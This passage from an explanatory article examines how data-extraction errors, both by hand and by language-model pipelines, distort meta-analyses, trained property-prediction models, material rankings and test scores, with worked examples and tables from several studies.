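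How much a mistake changes the pooled effect depends on the statistical model. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs between studies, so it weights the studies more equally. The same mistake gives a pooled effect of 4.3 with the DerSimonian–Laird method, a common version of this model.

That protection is weaker if the meta-analysis divides each study's effect by its standard deviation, as many do to compare studies that use different scales. The third study's standardised effect should be 8/10, or 0.8, but the mistake makes it 8/2, or 4. The effect itself is wrong, and weighting the studies more equally can't correct it.

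Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius (2022), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found that a widely cited meta-analysis of strength training had used a standard error in place of a standard deviation. In one of its studies, athletes' average squat rose from 123 to 148 kg in eight weeks. The standard deviation was 7.7 kg, which gives a standardised effect of 3.1 after a correction for small samples. The meta-analysis used the standard error, 1.7 kg, and got 14.1. An improvement of 14 standard deviations would have been about 110 kg. Nine of the 20 highly cited meta-analyses they examined had at least one such error, and the true number may be higher because they checked only the largest effects.

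Most mix-ups between standard errors and standard deviations are harder to notice. *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up* (Sandercock, 2024) re-ran a 2015 meta-analysis of how recreational football affects aerobic fitness. Nine of its 16 effects used a standard error as a standard deviation, although every source paper stated which one it reported. Only three of the nine were large enough to look suspicious. Correcting all nine reduced the pooled effect from 1.46 to 0.54 standard deviations.

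The same meta-analysis had concluded that football improves fitness more than running does. Correcting the mix-ups reduced that difference from 0.68 to 0.29, which was still statistically significant. Sandercock then noticed two pairs of studies that seemed to report the same participants. Without the suspected duplicates, the difference was 0.20 and no longer significant. The abstract attributes the loss of significance to the mix-ups alone, but it took both corrections.

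### How often do extraction errors change a conclusion?

These cases were found partly because their results looked odd, so they don't show how much a typical error matters. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 829 meta-analyses of treatment side effects against the original trials. They couldn't reproduce the data for 17.0% of 10,386 trials, and 66.8% of the meta-analyses had at least one such trial. People had extracted these data by hand, and 83% of the reviews reported using two extractors.

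The team corrected and re-ran 288 of the meta-analyses with errors:

| Change after correction | Share of the 288 |
|---|---|
| Effect changed by at least 20% | 12.8% |
| Effect changed by at least 50% | 4.5% |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 6.6% |
| Effect changed direction | 3.5% |

Most errors therefore had little effect on the results. About as many effects rose as fell after correction, so the errors didn't push the results consistently one way. The team couldn't trace some numbers to any source, so they didn't know the correct values. They left every meta-analysis with such a number out of the 288, so the effect of those errors is unknown.

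Extraction errors can change a result more when events are rare. If two of 50 patients die in the treatment group and one of 50 in the control group, the treatment appears to double the risk. Misreading the two as a one removes the difference. In 12.5% of the errors, reviewers had entered zero events when the trial didn't report the outcome. An extraction pipeline makes the same mistake when it treats a missing field as a zero.

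Smaller studies disagree about how often conclusions change. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* repeated the main analysis of ten reviews and could not fully replicate about half of them, but no new result differed meaningfully from the original. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* says that when Ford and colleagues reproduced eight meta-analyses, four lost statistical significance.

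A mistake in an automated pipeline can also affect the checks that follow. In *MetaRigor*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the stored output of three systems that automate meta-analysis. When a system matched a number to the wrong comparison, patient group or time point, the mistake could change the statistics and lead the system to assess the wrong result for bias. Both problems then reached the final report.

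### The direction survives better than the size

The intercropping comparison described earlier includes a direct test of what model-extracted data do to a published finding. The original meta-analysis asked whether growing two crops together saves more land when their growing seasons overlap less. It measured the saving with the land-equivalent ratio:

LER = (yield of crop 1 in the mixture / yield alone) + (yield of crop 2 in the mixture / yield alone).

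A ratio of 1.2 means that one hectare of the mixture produces as much as 1.2 hectares of separate crops. The other variable ranges from 0, when the seasons overlap completely, to 1, when they don't overlap. In the handmade data for the 90 papers, the ratio rises by 0.290 across that range, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.166 to 0.413.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the records each language model had extracted. With the single-prompt design, all six models gave positive slopes, five of them statistically significant, but the slopes were generally too steep. The closest estimate, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero, so a researcher with only those data couldn't have concluded that the effect exists.

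Random mistakes in the season overlap would normally flatten the slope, so the steeper slopes suggest a more systematic cause. Perhaps the records with enough data for the analysis weren't typical of the rest. Missing papers can affect the slope as much as misread ones. In the handmade data, the slope is about 0.211 for all 100 studies and 0.290 for the 90 that Lu and colleagues used, a difference not caused by the language models.

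### What wrong values do to a trained model

Researchers also use extracted data to train models that predict a property of new materials. Many models learn by minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded values, which gives large errors a disproportionate influence. If a value is wrong by 3 dex, or a factor of 1,000, its squared error is 9. Manoj and colleagues compare this with a correct record in their synthetic benchmark, where measurements typically vary by 0.043 dex:

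3² / 0.043² ≈ 5,000.

One unit error therefore adds as much to the total squared error as about 5,000 correct records. Its effect on the model during training is smaller, equal to that of about 70 correct records, because that effect grows in proportion to the error, not its square.

The figure of 5,000 assumes that the model predicts correct records as closely as repeated measurements agree. In the benchmark, materials also differ by about 0.12 dex for reasons the model's inputs don't explain. Including that difference lowers the ratio to about 550, which is still large.

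The effect on predictions was more modest. Manoj and colleagues trained models on data in which 15% of the records were wrong, then tested them on new materials with known true values:

| Training method | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Error-free data | 0.132 dex |
| All records, squared error | 0.175 dex |
| One median value per material | 0.171 dex |
| Training rule that limits the pull of large errors | 0.153 dex |
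| Less weight for suspicious records | 0.140 dex |
| Suspicious records removed or repaired | 0.136 dex |

Using the uncleaned data raised the average error from a factor of about 1.36 to about 1.50. Taking a median for each material barely helped because more than half of the materials had only one record. Cleaning recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but when the data had no errors, it removed some correct records and raised the prediction error from 0.132 to 0.139 dex.

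The laboratory's real data show a similar effect. When the team skipped the comparison between papers for its electro-optic database, the model's skill fell from 0.456 to 0.373. Skill measures how much smaller the model's error is, as a fraction, than the error from always guessing the average, so the prediction error rose by about 15%.

### Why errors collect at the top of a ranking

Errors do much more damage when researchers use the data to find the best material. In the same benchmark, when 15% of the records were wrong, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors. With 5% of the records wrong, the share was still 39%. Cleaning the data that had 15% errors reduced the share from 89% to 1%.

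Selecting the highest values in a table can concentrate its errors. Suppose a table lists 1,000 conductivities whose true values lie between 0.1 and 10 mS/cm, but ten are recorded too high by a factor of 1,000. Those ten are listed as between 100 and 10,000 mS/cm, above every correct value, so the top ten entries are all wrong even though only 1% of the table is.

Small errors cause a milder version of this effect, known as the optimiser's curse. If 100 electrolytes all have a true conductivity of 1.0 mS/cm and each measurement varies by about 10%, the highest measurement will typically be about 1.25 mS/cm. The measurements are right on average, but choosing the highest favours one that happened to come out too high.

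A model trained on the uncleaned data can make the problem worse. If errors make some materials look exceptional, the model may learn to predict that similar materials are exceptional too. A researcher who then uses it to find the best new composition may get candidates similar to the materials with wrong values.

Errors that wrongly place a material at the top of a ranking are easy to catch, since someone can check the top twenty values against their source papers before anyone makes a sample. This check misses materials whose values the pipeline recorded as too low. If the pipeline records an excellent electrolyte at a thousandth of its actual conductivity, the material ends up near the bottom of the ranking, where nobody looking for a high value will check it.

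These percentages apply only to the synthetic benchmark, but selection is likely to favour erroneous values in any real database where some errors are large compared with the differences between materials.

### Errors in the test data

Researchers usually test a model on records kept out of training. If those records come from the same uncleaned database, some of the test answers are wrong as well. A model that predicts the true value then gets a poor score on the records with wrong answers.

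| Test answers | Model trained on uncleaned data | Model trained on cleaned data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.175 dex | 0.136 dex | 22% |
| Uncleaned records | 0.319 dex | 0.269 dex | 16% |

Testing on uncleaned records makes both models' errors look about twice as large as they are. It also makes the benefit of cleaning look smaller in relative terms, although the absolute difference grows from 0.039 to 0.050 dex. The measured errors also varied three to five times as much from one artificial database to the next. This is the greater problem for a team with only one database, because the variation could hide a real improvement. A small test set that people have checked against the papers avoids this problem, even if the training data remain imperfect.

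### Identical inputs with different answers

Correct numbers can also limit a model if their conditions are missing. The indistinguishable fraction Φ, introduced earlier, is the share of records that match another in every recorded condition but differ in value by more than 10%. Suppose one paper provides four records:

| Record | Material | Recorded temperature | Conductivity |
|---|---|---|---|
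| 1 | Gel G | missing | 1.2 mS/cm |
| 2 | Gel G | missing | 4.0 mS/cm |
| 3 | Gel H | 25 °C | 0.5 mS/cm |
| 4 | Gel K | 25 °C | 0.8 mS/cm |

Records 1 and 2 are indistinguishable, so Φ is 2/4, or 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, the best single prediction for both is about 2.2 mS/cm, which is wrong by a factor of 1.8 for each. More training can't reduce that error, but restoring the temperatures of 25 °C and 60 °C would bring Φ to zero.

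In the electro-optic data, Φ ranges from 39% to 72% and is 54% for the fields the laboratory used in its own modelling study. The 54% figure is the most relevant for judging that model, because a condition recorded in the database doesn't help the model unless it is one of the model's inputs.

Adding data can reduce the amount of usable information. An improved extraction step found more records in one paper on bismuth ferrite, but the new values came without the conditions that distinguished them. According to Manoj and colleagues, the usable information from that paper fell to zero.

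Φ is only a rough measure of the damage. It counts two values that differ by 11% the same as two that differ tenfold. It also doesn't count a record with missing conditions unless the paper has a similar record that contradicts it. A low Φ is therefore weak evidence that the recorded conditions are complete, especially in a database with few measurements per paper.

### When imperfect data still help

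A larger database with some errors can be more useful than a smaller, more accurate one. Rao and colleagues tested this with AutoTPD+, which combines their pipeline's records with existing handmade ones. They trained the same kinds of model on AutoTPD+ and on the handmade PROTAC-DB, then tested the models on expert-checked records from 15 other papers. AutoTPD+ provided about twice as many training records, with 3,719 instead of 1,937 for potency and 2,075 instead of 1,031 for maximum degradation.

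| Predicted property and error measure | PROTAC-DB | AutoTPD+ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potency, root-mean-square error | 1.391 | 1.267 | 8.9% |
| Potency, average error | 1.166 | 1.012 | 13.1% |
| Maximum degradation, root-mean-square error | 23.7 points | 20.1 points | 14.9% |
| Maximum degradation, average error | 19.1 points | 15.6 points | 18.2% |

All four errors fell, but the confidence intervals for all the reductions except the third included zero, which is unsurprising with 15 test papers. When the team also included measurements reported only as "more than" or "less than" a value, the reductions were smaller, at 2.7% to 15.5%.

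The potency scale is logarithmic, so an average error of 1.012 means even the better model is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of records from the effect of their quality. To do that, Rao and colleagues would have to compare equally large samples from the two databases.

More data compensate for errors mainly when the errors cancel out. Suppose the conductivities of similar electrolytes vary by 0.5 dex, and a researcher wants their average on a logarithmic scale. A person extracts 25 values correctly, while a pipeline extracts 100 and gets 10% of them wrong by a factor of ten.

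| Data | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 25 correct values | 0.10 dex |
| 100 values, errors equally often too high and too low | 0.06 dex |
| 100 values, all errors too low | 0.12 dex |

Averaging 10,000 values would almost eliminate the effect of the pipeline's random errors, but errors that all go in the same direction would still make the average about 0.10 dex too low.

The pipeline is therefore most likely to help when the handmade database is small or covers only the most successful materials, and when the analysis uses many records together. AutoTPD+ was a favourable case in both respects, because its models were trained on thousands of records and its pipeline kept weak and inactive compounds that curators may leave out. The pipeline is least likely to help when it misreads a convention that many papers use, or when the result depends on a few extreme values.
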